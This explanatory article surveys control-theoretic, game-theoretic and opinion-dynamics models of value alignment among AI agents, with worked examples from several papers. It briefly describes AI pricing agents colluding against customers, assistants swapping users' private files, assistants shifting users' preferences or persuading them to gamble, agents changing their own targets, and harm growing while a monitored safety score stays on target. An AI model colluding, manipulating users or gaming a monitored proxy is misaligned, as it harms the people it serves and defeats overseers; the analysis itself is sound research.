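# Control theory and network dynamics as models of value alignment among interacting AI agents

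## What the models contain and where they put values

Control theory is the mathematics and engineering of steering systems that change over time, from room heating to aircraft. Network dynamics is the study of how connected parts, such as generators on a power grid or people who trade opinions, influence one another. Researchers have used ideas from both fields and from game theory to describe value alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people want or believe is right. Much of this work concerns AI agents, programs that pursue tasks over many steps with little supervision, and what happens when they interact with each other as well as with people.

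Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research relies too heavily on observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise, and that control theory could supply the missing guarantees. One obvious objection is that a language model has billions of parameters and behaves in ways that resist formal modelling. Perrier replies that some branches of control theory exist for noisy and uncertain systems, and that even an approximate model can yield useful safety bounds. How useful these bounds are depends on which quantity in the model represents a value and whether it can be measured.

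### A room, a heater and a thermostat

A dynamical system is anything whose present condition, together with what acts on it, determines what comes next. Take a heated room. Its state, meaning the variables one needs in order to predict it, is a single number, the temperature T. The heat from the furnace is the control input, the quantity someone can set. The thermometer reading is the output. The cold outside is a disturbance: it changes the state, and nobody in the house controls it. Suppose that in each ten-minute step the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, while the furnace adds u degrees:

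next T = T − 0.1 × (T − outside) + u

Feedback means that the input depends on the output. The household thermostat in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* switches a furnace fully on or off, so the temperature cycles around the setting. The calculation is easier for a device that varies the heat smoothly, supplying u = k × (65 − reading), where 65 °F is the target and k sets how strongly the device reacts to an error. With 50 °F outside and k = 0.4, a room that starts at 50 warms to 56, 59, 60.5 and so on towards 62. It levels off three degrees below the target because at 65 the device would supply no heat, while the room would still lose 1.5 degrees a step.

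If the outside temperature then falls to 40, the room settles at 60, two degrees lower than before. If the furnace had instead kept running at the fixed output that held the room at 62, the room would have dropped ten degrees, to 52. The effect of feedback is stronger in Pearson's cruise-control example, where a slight hill slows the car by 5 miles per hour without feedback and by about 0.05 with it.

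A system is stable if it returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. In the room, each step multiplies any deviation from the resting point by 0.9 − k. At k = 0.4, the deviation halves every step. At k = 1.4, the temperature overshoots and swings back, but the swings die out, and the resting point is 64, closer to the target. At k = 2, with a device that can cool as well as heat, every swing is a tenth larger than the one before, so the temperature never settles. Reacting harder helps up to a point, but beyond it the system becomes unstable. A public-address system squeals for the same reason when someone turns the amplifier up too far.

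A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Suppose a house has two identical rooms and one duct that blows equal heat into both. If both rooms start at 60, no heating schedule can bring one to 65 and leave the other at 60. If the heater is instead in one room and a door between the rooms is open, some schedule of heating and cooling can reach any pair of temperatures, though perhaps only for a moment. The standard test for linear systems, the Kalman rank condition, checks whether the input's direct effect and its effects at later steps point in as many independent directions as there are state variables. The shared duct fails this test because it always pushes both rooms equally, which gives only one direction for two variables.

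Biccari, Ko and Zuazua (2019), in *Dynamics and Control for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, apply the test to agents whose opinions drift towards those of their neighbours, and ask whether pushing on one agent can bring them all to a common opinion in finite time. The test determines only whether this is possible. For a sparsely connected network of N agents, they show that the time needed grows like N² or, if the time is fixed, that the force needed grows exponentially with N. A network can therefore pass the test and still be impractical to control.

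All of this controls the thermometer reading. Whether it also controls the temperature people care about depends on where the thermometer is. In Pearson's example, a thermostat near a roaring fireplace registers warmth while someone freezes in the study. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

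In Perrier's own toy model, the state is the list of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The input is the training update, and the output is a safety score, for instance for toxicity, which the controller keeps near a target. The model assumes that the score is a known weighted sum of the weights plus some noise. Here too, someone must supply that sum as the measure of safety before the mathematics can be applied.

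### Agents, games and one dilemma

An agent is a system that observes, acts and may learn, whether it is a program, a language model or a person. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its reward is the number it receives after each step, and training pushes the policy towards collecting as much reward as possible. A thermostat is nearly an agent. Its policy is to heat in proportion to the error, and one could train a program to do the same job by rewarding small errors.

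Two agents controlling the temperature of one house, each with its own target temperature, require a different model. In a Markov game, the agents' joint actions change a shared state and give each agent its own reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Perrier describes a related continuous-time model of two AI systems, in which each system's state changes with the actions of both and each system has its own objective.

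An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Engineers also use the word for the point where a process stops changing, such as the temperature at which a room settles. An equilibrium in a game describes the agents' incentives, and learning agents may never reach one.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort games by how far the players' interests coincide, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Pure conflict is rarer than the fame of chess and poker suggests. Two players with two actions each, ranking the four outcomes, can be in 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Among the mixed-motive games is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting though all would be better off if all cooperated. The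 prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"), 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating alone (the "sucker's payoff"). A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). If B cooperates with probability p, A gets 3p on average by cooperating and 1 + 4p by defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + p for any p. The same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It yields 2 in total, while mutual cooperation would have yielded 6.

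Repeating the game changes the answer because the agents can now observe what each did in the last round. That record becomes the state, and a policy can depend on it. Tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose that after every round another one follows with probability q. Against tit for tat, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, steady defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn. When q is at least two thirds, which means an expected three rounds or more, neither kind of defection has a higher expected total than steady cooperation, and two agents playing tit for tat are in equilibrium. Two agents who always defect are also in equilibrium. The payoff matrix alone does not determine which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches. That depends on their learning dynamics, which are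 the path their policies follow while both learn at once.

### Four things called a value

In ordinary speech, a value is something like fairness or privacy. In their survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly treat values as principles that guide behaviour at the level of humanity, a nation or industry, or an organisation. They say that value alignment requires an AI system to tell right from wrong. Every mathematical model has to replace this definition with a number, and models differ in how they do so.

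*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) takes the most literal approach, representing a person's values as a point in a space of several dimensions. The point moves as the person explores, learns and listens to others. A personal AI assistant keeps its own estimate of the point, and the alignment error is the distance between the point and the estimate. For example, if the person is at (0.6, 0.2) and the estimate is (0.3, 0.6), the error is 0.5.

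Under this definition, the alignment error can fall to zero mainly because the person has changed. In the model the estimate moves towards the person, but the person also moves towards the estimate, because people who rely on an assistant pick up its slant. If the person starts at 1 on a single axis, the estimate starts at 0, and there are no other influences, the two can close the gap at different rates. When the estimate closes a tenth of the gap in each step and the person four tenths, they meet at 0.2, and the person has covered four fifths of the distance. The same pull produces what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in, their chief worry, in which an assistant anchored to someone's past keeps that person there while the world changes. They also concede that their model treats the direction in which society moves as the right one, so it cannot distinguish a healthy change of norms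 from a harmful one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, likewise make preferences part of the changing state, but divide them into layers that may conflict: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Nobody observes this state directly, and asking about it can alter it. For example, people favour a medical treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate, so the wording of the question helps form the preference being recorded.

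Kanwal and Tran point out that standard reinforcement learning leaves preferences outside the state, in a fixed reward function. If the designer does not fully know that function, the unknown part becomes a hidden parameter. Suppose a traveller loses 1 unit of reward for each minute on the road and w units for each dollar spent, and only the traveller knows w. A machine that watches the traveller pay 6 dollars to save 10 minutes can infer that w is at most 10/6, or about 1.7. In assistance games, which start from this set-up, a person and a machine share one reward whose parameters only the person knows. The inference is valid only if w stays fixed and the traveller's choice reflects it, which Kanwal and Tran doubt.

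A value can also be a side in a dispute. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) give language models pairs of opposing positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and ask each model which it supports. The group's opinion is the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other, divided by the total, so a split of 40 to 10 gives 0.6. This is the easiest of these quantities to measure because it only requires asking the agents, but they may not act on the opinions they state.

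In the payoff matrix, the agents' values are the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Dafoe and colleagues state that research on cooperation takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. The analysis is the same whether the 5 stands for profit, safety or spite.

| "Value" is | Who holds it | What would count as alignment | Can one measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point that moves | The person; the assistant holds an estimate | A small distance between point and estimate | Exactly in a simulation; in life only by inference |
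| An opinion for or against | Each agent | For De Marzo and colleagues, the group taking the side it reaches from an even start | Yes, by asking |
| A hidden parameter of a reward function | The person | The machine acting so as to raise the person's reward | Not directly; choices give evidence |
| A payoff | Each player | A player's payoffs matching those of the person it acts for | Known in a game someone designed; otherwise an estimate |

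A theorem about one row seldom applies to another. For example, a proof that a group of agents converges on a single opinion does not show whether a machine has worked out w.

### Agreement, cooperation and alignment

Papers in this literature often conflate three claims: that agents agree with one another, that they cooperate, and that they do what people want. Each can be true without the other two.

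- Agreement alone: two translation programs settle on the same wrong word for a drug. Neither gains by it, and the patient wanted the right one.
- Cooperation alone: two assistants with opposite views on which files matter swap their users' private files. Each gets what it rates more highly, and both users had forbidden it.
- Alignment alone: two bidding programs disagree about what a painting is worth and fight over it at auction. Each does exactly what its owner asked.

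The word "alignment" can mislead here because it does not always refer to what people want. Biccari and colleagues use "alignment models" for systems in which the pull between two agents depends on how far apart their opinions are, regardless of anyone's wishes. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it has settled on the side opposite to the one it reaches from an even split. If training had given the models a bias that people dislike, the "misaligned" group would be the one doing what people want. Agreement also need not reflect what the members themselves favour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports groups of 24 language-model agents that reached consensus on a word the agents had initially disfavoured.

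Cooperation between players can harm people the matrix leaves out, as in a price cartel. Let "cooperate" mean keeping the price high and "defect" mean undercutting. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high get 3 each, compared with 1 each in a price war. This is a success by the standards of the game, but the matrix omits the customers, who pay for it. If the high price costs them 10 and the sellers gain 4 in total, everyone together is 6 worse off, and a competition authority would rightly want the sellers to defect. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms may make such collusion more likely even without explicit communication, and Perrier lists harmful collusion against humans among the bad equilibria that a designer should look for.

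The pricing programs may be serving their owners faithfully, so calling an agent aligned is incomplete without saying with whom. Dafoe and colleagues separate "vertical" problems, where a machine acts on behalf of one person (its principal), from "horizontal" ones, where the wishes of several principals all count. They conjecture that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, since cooperation by definition benefits those who take part and its harms fall on those left out. That argument is weakest when the group left out is large, as a cartel's customers usually are.

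## Values as a quantity held on target by feedback

A thermostat needs a sensor, a target and something to adjust. Perrier argues that alignment research should specify the equivalents for every safety measure, and proposes an Alignment Control Stack, a list of ten layers at which someone can measure an AI system and intervene. The layers are hardware, system software, programming frameworks, model architecture, training, outputs, internal representations, rewards, agent interactions and society. The list can be used to find measures that interfere with each other. For instance, badly chosen training data can undermine a good filter on the outputs.

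The most common alignment method works as a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted scores. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the language model as the "plant", the engineering term for the system being controlled, and the reward model as the source of feedback. *When control meets large language models* (2026) also treats human feedback as a closed loop. However, the loop normally operates only during training. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, the preference data stay the same after deployment, while users and the world change. Other controllers steer the text as the model produces it, without changing the model's weights, but they still need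 a measure of what to avoid, such as toxicity.

### Holding a safety score on target

Perrier's toy model covers two of the ten layers, training and output. Write w for the list of weights, u for the training update and y for the safety score:

next w = w − u + training noise

y = c · w + measurement noise

The read-out, c, gives how much each weight contributes to the score. The controller's objective penalizes large updates and the distance between the weights and a desired setting w*. A standard calculation gives the update rule with the lowest expected total penalty. Since nobody observes the weights directly at run time, a Kalman filter estimates them. It predicts the next score, then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and squared penalties, an engineer can design the filter and the controller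 separately, and the combination is still optimal.

The update rule that Perrier prints depends on the weights w but not on their target values w*, so it drives every weight towards zero, which would leave no working model. Replacing w with w − w* fixes the rule, but then someone must already know the weights of a well-behaved model, and they could install those weights directly.

A different problem arises when the read-out doesn't determine the weights. For example, a model might have two weights and a score equal to their sum, with a target score of 1. If the weights are 3 and 1, the score is 4. A controller that removes half the excess at each step, split equally between the weights, moves them to 2.25 and 0.25, then to 1.875 and −0.125. The score falls to 2.5, then 1.75, and continues toward 1. The difference between the weights is still 2, which can't be inferred from any series of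 scores because weights of 1 and 3 would have produced the same scores.

Engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its state. This one is not observable, and training noise adds to the uncertainty about its state. If each of two weights receives independent noise of variance 1 at every step, the standard deviation of their difference reaches 10 after 50 steps and keeps growing. The steady Kalman filter in Perrier's solution therefore does not exist when there are two or more noisy weights and only one score.

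The controller can still hold the score at 1, because the score depends only on the sum. If the harm people care about also depends on the difference, that harm can grow while the score stays on target. Perrier discusses a version of this objection as Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that every optimisation method has this problem, and that robust control can at least prepare for the worst case. Robust control works when someone can bound the error, for example if each entry of c is known to within ten per cent. It does not help with a harm that the score leaves out altogether. Perrier reports no experiment that estimates c for a real model.

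### An agent that changes its own controller

In Perrier's example, the controller is outside the model and follows a fixed rule. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an AI agent that can alter the controller while it runs. They define agency as the authority to do this and distinguish it from autonomy. A thermostat is autonomous, since it works without help, but it has no agency because its rule never changes.

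They describe five levels of agency, which a heating system can illustrate. At the first level, the system follows a fixed rule. At the second, it stores past readings and adjusts how strongly it reacts to an error. At the third, it can switch between several rules or use a weather forecast. At the fourth, it can rearrange how the sensors, forecast and heater work together. The fifth level is the only one at which the system can change the target itself, for example from 65 °F to 60 °F.

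Each of these powers can make a stable system unstable, even when every available rule is stable by itself. To find out how much change is safe, Eslami and Yu follow a quantity that resembles energy. It is zero at the resting point, and any one fixed rule makes it shrink at a rate of at least γ. Adjusting parameters, revising goals and waiting for slow computations all reduce this rate. Switching between rules can make the quantity jump. The system is stable if

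γ > cost of adapting + cost of revising goals + cost of delay + cost of switching + cost of rearranging

They call this a stability budget. In one simulation, γ is 0.609 per second. Adaptation subtracts 0.120 and delay subtracts 0.075. Each switch can multiply the energy by up to 2.2, so switching every four seconds subtracts another ln(2.2)/4, or 0.197. That leaves a margin of 0.217, and the system settles. In a second simulation, the agent adapts much faster, reacts later and may switch every 0.4 seconds. The deductions total 5.271, far above the budget, and the system diverges. A positive margin guarantees stability, but a system with a negative margin may still be stable.

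The framework covers a single agent. With several agents, each may control a different item in the budget without knowing how much the others are using. For example, if γ is 0.609, one agent could use 0.35 for adapting and see a margin of 0.259, while a second uses 0.35 for switching and sees the same margin. Together they exceed the budget by 0.091. Eslami and Yu conclude that no single agent can in general check or enforce the condition, so the agents need either a shared budget or a supervisor. They leave both to future work.

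The simulations use systems with only a few variables, whose costs can be calculated. The paper acknowledges that the same costs may be hard to bound for a language model, and it sets the ambiguity of natural-language instructions to zero. The theorem also has limited bearing on values, because it shows when an agent's goals and behaviour settle at a given reference point, but someone still has to choose that point.

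### Regulating what a user comes to want

The target may also move because the AI system changes the people who set it. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the state includes a person's beliefs and layered preferences. The inputs are the assistant's actions and the design of the interaction, such as how options are presented. Separating these two inputs helps show whether a change in someone's preferences came from the algorithm or from designers' choices.

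The assistant tries to raise the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints. It must not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, make their factual beliefs less accurate, or shift their preferences beyond a certain limit. The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open. At the end of the period, the person should still endorse what happened.

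Kanwal and Tran define this shift relative to a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed under some other policy. Suppose a person would have stayed at 0.50 on a single axis, but with the assistant moves to 0.52, 0.55 and then 0.59. The gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 add up to 0.16, which is within a total allowance of 0.20 but exceeds one of 0.15. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each moment and describe this as a limit on speed, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. With a cap of 0.10, the person could still jump from 0.50 to 0.59 in one step.

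The size of the gap depends on the baseline chosen. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant, so measuring the gap requires a forecast or a comparison group. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that no intervention is a poor baseline where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The endorsement constraint has a related weakness, because it relies on the person's final preferences, which the assistant helped to form. An assistant that persuaded someone to gamble and to be glad of it could satisfy that constraint, so preventing this would have to depend on the limit on influence.

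A stricter rule could prevent such cases but make the assistant useless. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every possible version of the person's preferences. They expect the criterion to recommend inaction in many real situations.

The paper's own proposal is a sketch without experiments. It leaves open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distances between them, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. When there are many users, their preferences also influence each other, so an assistant can affect people who never use it.

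### A user, an assistant and a moving optimum

Tomašev and colleagues make this kind of influence specific enough to calculate. Besides the user's values V and the assistant's record of them M, their model contains a third point, E. This is the set of values that would serve the user best under current social conditions, and it moves over time. For one user, without random exploration, the changes per step are:

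change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user moves towards the assistant's record with strength α and learns from experience at rate w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. In the version with many users, each user also moves towards the average values of their neighbours.

Now let E move steadily in one direction, by a distance v per step. Eventually V and M move at the same speed as E, and the distances between all three stay constant. For the record to move by v per step, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the record trails the user by v/λ. This trailing record pulls the user backwards by αv/λ. The user's learning must overcome that pull and also supply the forward movement v:

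w(E − V) = v + αv/λ

Dividing by w gives the user's distance behind E:

user's lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

By default, Tomašev and colleagues set the learning rate w to 0.05, the assistant's updating rate λ to 0.1, the influence α to 0.1 and the movement of E to 0.002 per step. The results at three levels of influence are:

| Influence α | Record behind user | User behind E | Record behind E |
|---|---|---|---|
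| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The user lags by 0.04 even without any influence, because learning takes time. The default influence doubles this lag, and an influence of 0.4 makes it five times as large. The alignment error stays at 0.02 in all three cases, so a developer who monitored only that error would see no difference between them.

The user would not notice either. In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant depends on how well the record matches their values, and an error of 0.02 gives a probability of 99.8 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user keeps relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind. The damage at these settings is modest. Tasks the assistant carries out score 0.98 at the default influence and 0.91 at 0.4, on a utility scale with a maximum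 of 1.

These figures assume that E moves steadily in one direction. In the simulations of gradual change, E instead takes each step in a random direction, so many steps cancel out. For one user with no other source of randomness, the typical distance from E is about 0.009 at an influence of 0.1 and 0.014 at 0.4. The lag still grows with influence, but it is at most about a tenth of the figure in the table. Tomašev and colleagues describe the steady-drift result as a lower bound for noisy conditions, which is correct only if the noise is added to a steady drift.

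The paper also simulates a sudden jump of 1.5 in E. Users with an influence of 0.1 recover quickly. Those with 0.5 appear trapped far from E, but only because they recover slowly and the simulation ends 120 steps after the jump. The paper proves that the model is stable for all positive settings, so users always return to E if it stays still. At the default learning rates, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps with an influence of 0.1 and about every 89 steps with 0.5. In real life, a slow recovery could last for years.

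The lag grows further if the assistant also filters what the user learns about the world. Suppose half of what the user takes to be E is really the assistant's record. At the default settings, this halves the user's effective learning rate to 0.025, raises the effective influence to 0.125, and increases the lag from 0.08 to 0.18.

A developer can also give the assistant values of its own, which Tomašev and colleagues represent by a fixed point C that attracts the record. If the record moves towards C at the same rate as towards the user, and the other settings keep their defaults, a user facing a stationary E ends up exactly halfway between E and C. As long as C and E differ, the user never reaches E, rather than just reaching it late.

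### Letting go when the world changes

The lag formula suggests one way to help the user, which is to update the record faster. With an influence of 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the lag from 0.20 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues also propose reducing the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from E:

change in α = −η × α × (distance from V to E)² + κ × (normal α − α)

The first term lowers the influence when the distance is large. The second term returns it to normal once the user has caught up. For example, with η = 1, κ = 0.05 and a normal influence of 0.8, a user who stayed at a distance of 1 from E would experience an influence of about 0.04.

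In the simulation, this rule alone lets the user move towards the new E, but the record stays near the old one, so the assistant pulls the user back when it regains its influence. A second rule therefore increases the assistant's updating rate λ in line with the same squared distance, so that the record follows the user to the new position.

Both rules require measuring how far the user's values are from E. An assistant that could measure this reliably could soon work out where E is, and might do better to tell the user. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on a proxy. If the proxy were the user's reported happiness, for instance, the assistant could raise it without bringing the user's values any closer to E.

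There is also probably no single best set of values to measure, and the model does not distinguish harmful changes in norms from healthy ones. If informing on neighbours became normal, someone who refused to do it would be far from E in the model, so the adaptive rule would weaken the assistant's support for that person's existing values when they most needed it.

In their central theorem, Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, total error always rises with α, which measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user's values towards its record. They call α "alignment strength" and note that this usage is not standard. In the model, the assistant carries out the user's tasks according to its record whatever the value of α. The theorem therefore concerns influence over the user and gives no reason to make an assistant less faithful to instructions.

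The result also depends on the assistant knowing only the user's past values, so that when E moves steadily, its influence can only pull the user backwards. A real assistant may know about a new law or an argument that the user has never heard. If it pulled the user towards E itself, the lag would be v/(w + α). At an influence of 0.1 this is about 0.013, compared with 0.04 for a user without an assistant, and more influence would reduce it further.

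### Control against competition

The point E is a target that the world supplies for values. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) argues that goals have no such target. Reality corrects false beliefs, and supply and demand correct prices, but no fact about the world determines what an agent ought to want. Goals therefore change only when someone controls them or when competition favours some of them over others.

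In Qian's model, each agent has a goal k and a share of a common resource such as computing power. A principal pulls every goal towards a target k* at rate γ, the control gain. Agents that earn more than average increase their share. The quantity of interest is the average goal, weighted by these shares.

Suppose two agents have equal shares of a resource, goals of 0.2 and −0.2, and a target of 0. If a goal one unit higher raises an agent's growth rate by 0.5, which Qian calls the reward pull g, the first agent grows 0.1 faster than average and the second 0.1 slower. Since each holds half the resource, the first gains share at a rate of 0.05 and the second loses it at the same rate. This raises the average goal at a rate of 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02.

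The same number results from multiplying the reward pull by the variance of the goals, V, which measures their spread. (This V is unrelated to the user's values in the previous model.) Here the variance is 0.04, and 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. In general:

change in average goal = −γ × (average goal − k*) + V × g

The average stops moving when control and competition balance:

average goal − k* = V × g / γ

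With a control gain of 0.1, the average settles 0.2 away from the target. Qian notes that this is a textbook result in control theory. It has the same form as the thermostat's three-degree shortfall, where a constant loss of heat opposes a correction proportional to the error. Doubling the gain γ would halve the distance, and setting g to zero would remove it. Qian therefore recommends changing what the environment rewards, for instance through payments, before spending more on oversight.

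The calculation treats V as constant, but the principal's control also changes V. The control pulls each goal towards k* at rate γ, so the distances between goals shrink at that rate, and the variance shrinks twice as fast because it depends on squared distances. In the example, the two goals are at about 0.07 and −0.07 after 10 units of time and at 0.01 and −0.01 after 30. The average then cannot be further than 0.01 from the target, however much of the resource the first agent has captured. The residual of 0.2 disappears if nothing creates new differences between the goals.

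The residual lasts only if something keeps renewing the spread, such as new agents or random variation in training. If this adds variance at a constant rate n without skewing the distribution, the variance settles at n/2γ and the residual becomes n × g / 2γ². With n = 0.008 and the other numbers as before, the residual is again 0.2. But doubling the control gain now cuts it to 0.05, a quarter of its earlier value instead of half, because stronger control also reduces the spread on which competition acts. Oversight is therefore more effective than Qian's formula predicts, although only removing the reward pull eliminates the residual.

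Qian set the predictions and criteria in advance, then tested the original formula on populations of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Across 72 runs with different levels of reward pull and control, the spread of goals collapsed and never rose above 4.85, short of the 5.31 Qian had required for a valid test. The agents gathered around common positions, and changes in reward or control produced sudden jumps instead of the gradual response the formula predicts. Earlier attempts with smaller models had also failed to produce the required conditions. Qian withdrew the claim that the formula describes real populations of language models but kept it as a mathematical result.

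In these runs, near the point where the population jumped from one position to another, reducing the reward pull brought every run to the target, while increasing the control gain had no effect. This fits Qian's advice about incentives, but the comparison was exploratory. The formula cannot explain the result, because with no spread it predicts that the agents should already have been at the target.

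## Averaging over a network, and whether language models do it

People and AI agents also pick up values from those around them. Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views spread through a group, gives each agent a number for its opinion, such as 0 for "against" and 1 for "in favour", and a rule for changing that number after contact with others. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, note that researchers often model social norms and personal values the same way. The best-known rules are forms of averaging, and several research groups have tested whether networks of language models follow them.

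### Three rules for changing an opinion

Under the DeGroot rule, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its neighbours in the network. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose agents A, B and C form a line, with B in the middle, and each moves its opinion a quarter of the way towards each neighbour's. Opinions of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.075, 0.375 and 0.75 after one round, and all three approach 0.4, the average of the initial opinions.

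The graph Laplacian, L, is a table that records who has a link to whom. Each agent has a row, which contains the number of its neighbours in the agent's own column, −1 in each neighbour's column and 0 elsewhere. For the line, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying L by the opinions gives each agent's total difference from its neighbours, here −0.3, −0.3 and 0.6, so the rule becomes

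next opinions = opinions − 0.25 × L × opinions

Multiplying certain patterns of opinion by L only scales them, by a factor called an eigenvalue. Complete agreement has eigenvalue 0 because nobody differs from anyone. In the line, the pattern in which A and C deviate equally in opposite directions has eigenvalue 1, so each round multiplies it by 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The pattern in which A and C deviate equally in the same direction, and B twice as far in the other, has eigenvalue 3, so each round multiplies it by 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25. The pattern with eigenvalue 1 therefore soon accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement, which is why the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, known as the algebraic connectivity, sets the speed of agreement.

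A link between A and C would raise the second eigenvalue from 1 to 3, and three quarters of the disagreement would then disappear in each round. The second eigenvalue is 0 in a network with two unconnected parts, and the parts may never agree. Some papers instead use the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, for which a smaller number means faster agreement. It is 0.75 for the line, so disagreement halves every ln 2 / −ln 0.75 ≈ 2.4 rounds.

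DeGroot agents reach consensus if a chain of influence leads from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight. Without the second condition, two agents with opinions 0 and 1 could adopt each other's opinion at every step and keep swapping forever. The consensus is an average of the opening opinions, weighted by each agent's influence. If A gives B's opinion a weight of 0.2 and B gives A's a weight of 0.4, A's opening opinion counts twice as much as B's.

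The Friedkin-Johnsen rule adds a pull towards each agent's first opinion. If two agents start at 0 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.8 to the average of their current opinions and 0.2 to its own first opinion, they settle at 0.4 and 0.6. When every agent gives some weight to its first opinion, the group never reaches consensus unless it started in agreement. It still settles quickly, because with these weights the distance from the final opinions shrinks by at least a fifth per round in any network.

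In bounded-confidence models, agents average only with those whose opinions are close enough to their own. If four agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and each considers only opinions within 0.3 of its own, the first two meet at 0.1 and the others at 0.9. The two pairs then stay apart, because a gap between neighbouring opinions never closes once it is wider than the limit. With a limit of 0.7, all four meet at 0.5 in the third round.

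None of these rules can take an opinion outside the range in which the group started. The proof takes two lines:

- Let m be the lowest and M the highest opening opinion. An average of numbers between m and M, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, also lies between m and M.
- The second round therefore averages numbers from the same range, and so does every later round.

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule only adds each agent's opening opinion to the average, and bounded confidence only leaves some opinions out. Neither change lets an opinion move outside the range of the opening opinions, so a single opinion that clearly does so rules out plain averaging and both variants, whatever the weights.

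### Groups that need different values

Tomašev and colleagues add averaging to the model in which each user has a personal assistant and an optimum E, the values that would serve that user best. With many users, E can differ between groups. Each user moves towards every neighbour with strength s and towards their own E at the learning rate w. If the optima stay fixed, each assistant's record of its user's values eventually matches those values and stops influencing the user. The assistants therefore affect how fast the population settles, but not which values it settles on.

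Take two linked users with optima of +1 and −1, where s and w are both 0.05. By symmetry, they settle at opposite points, v and −v. For the first user, learning and social pull must balance:

0.05 × (1 − v) = 0.05 × 2v

This gives v = 1/3, so the users end at +1/3 and −1/3, each two thirds of the way from their own optimum to the midpoint between them. Each has a utility of 0.41 out of a maximum of 1. If the social tie were ten times as strong, they would settle at about +0.05 and −0.05, each with a utility of 0.16.

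The same calculation works for any network. A pattern of differences with Laplacian eigenvalue μ shrinks to w / (w + s × μ) of its original size. For the two users, μ is 2. As s grows, every pattern except complete agreement vanishes, and everyone ends at the average of all the optima. In the example, that average is 0, which suits neither user. Tomašev and colleagues call this convergence normative mode collapse. The average squared error then equals the variance of the optima, so the loss is greatest in the most diverse societies.

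The size of this effect depends on whether the social pull is a sum or an average over neighbours. The theorem uses a sum, so the pull grows with every additional friend. In the main simulations, users move towards the average of their neighbours, so extra friends add nothing. For 20 users in two equal groups with optima of +1 and −1, all linked to each other and with the same weights as before, the groups settle at about ±0.05 with the sum and about ±0.49 with the average. In general, the averaging version with equal weights gives ±1 / (1 + 2f), where f is the share of each user's neighbours who belong to the other group, so the groups always keep at least a third of the difference between their optima. The claim that densely connected societies lose their subcultures is therefore much weaker in the averaging version.

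Social ties can also help. In simulations where users' values fluctuate strongly at random, Tomašev and colleagues find that more social influence raises utility, because neighbours' errors partly cancel. An assistant with fixed values can also make users more alike, even if they never meet. At the settings described earlier, it leaves each user halfway between its values and that user's optimum, so an assistant with values at 0 would bring the two groups to +1/2 and −1/2.

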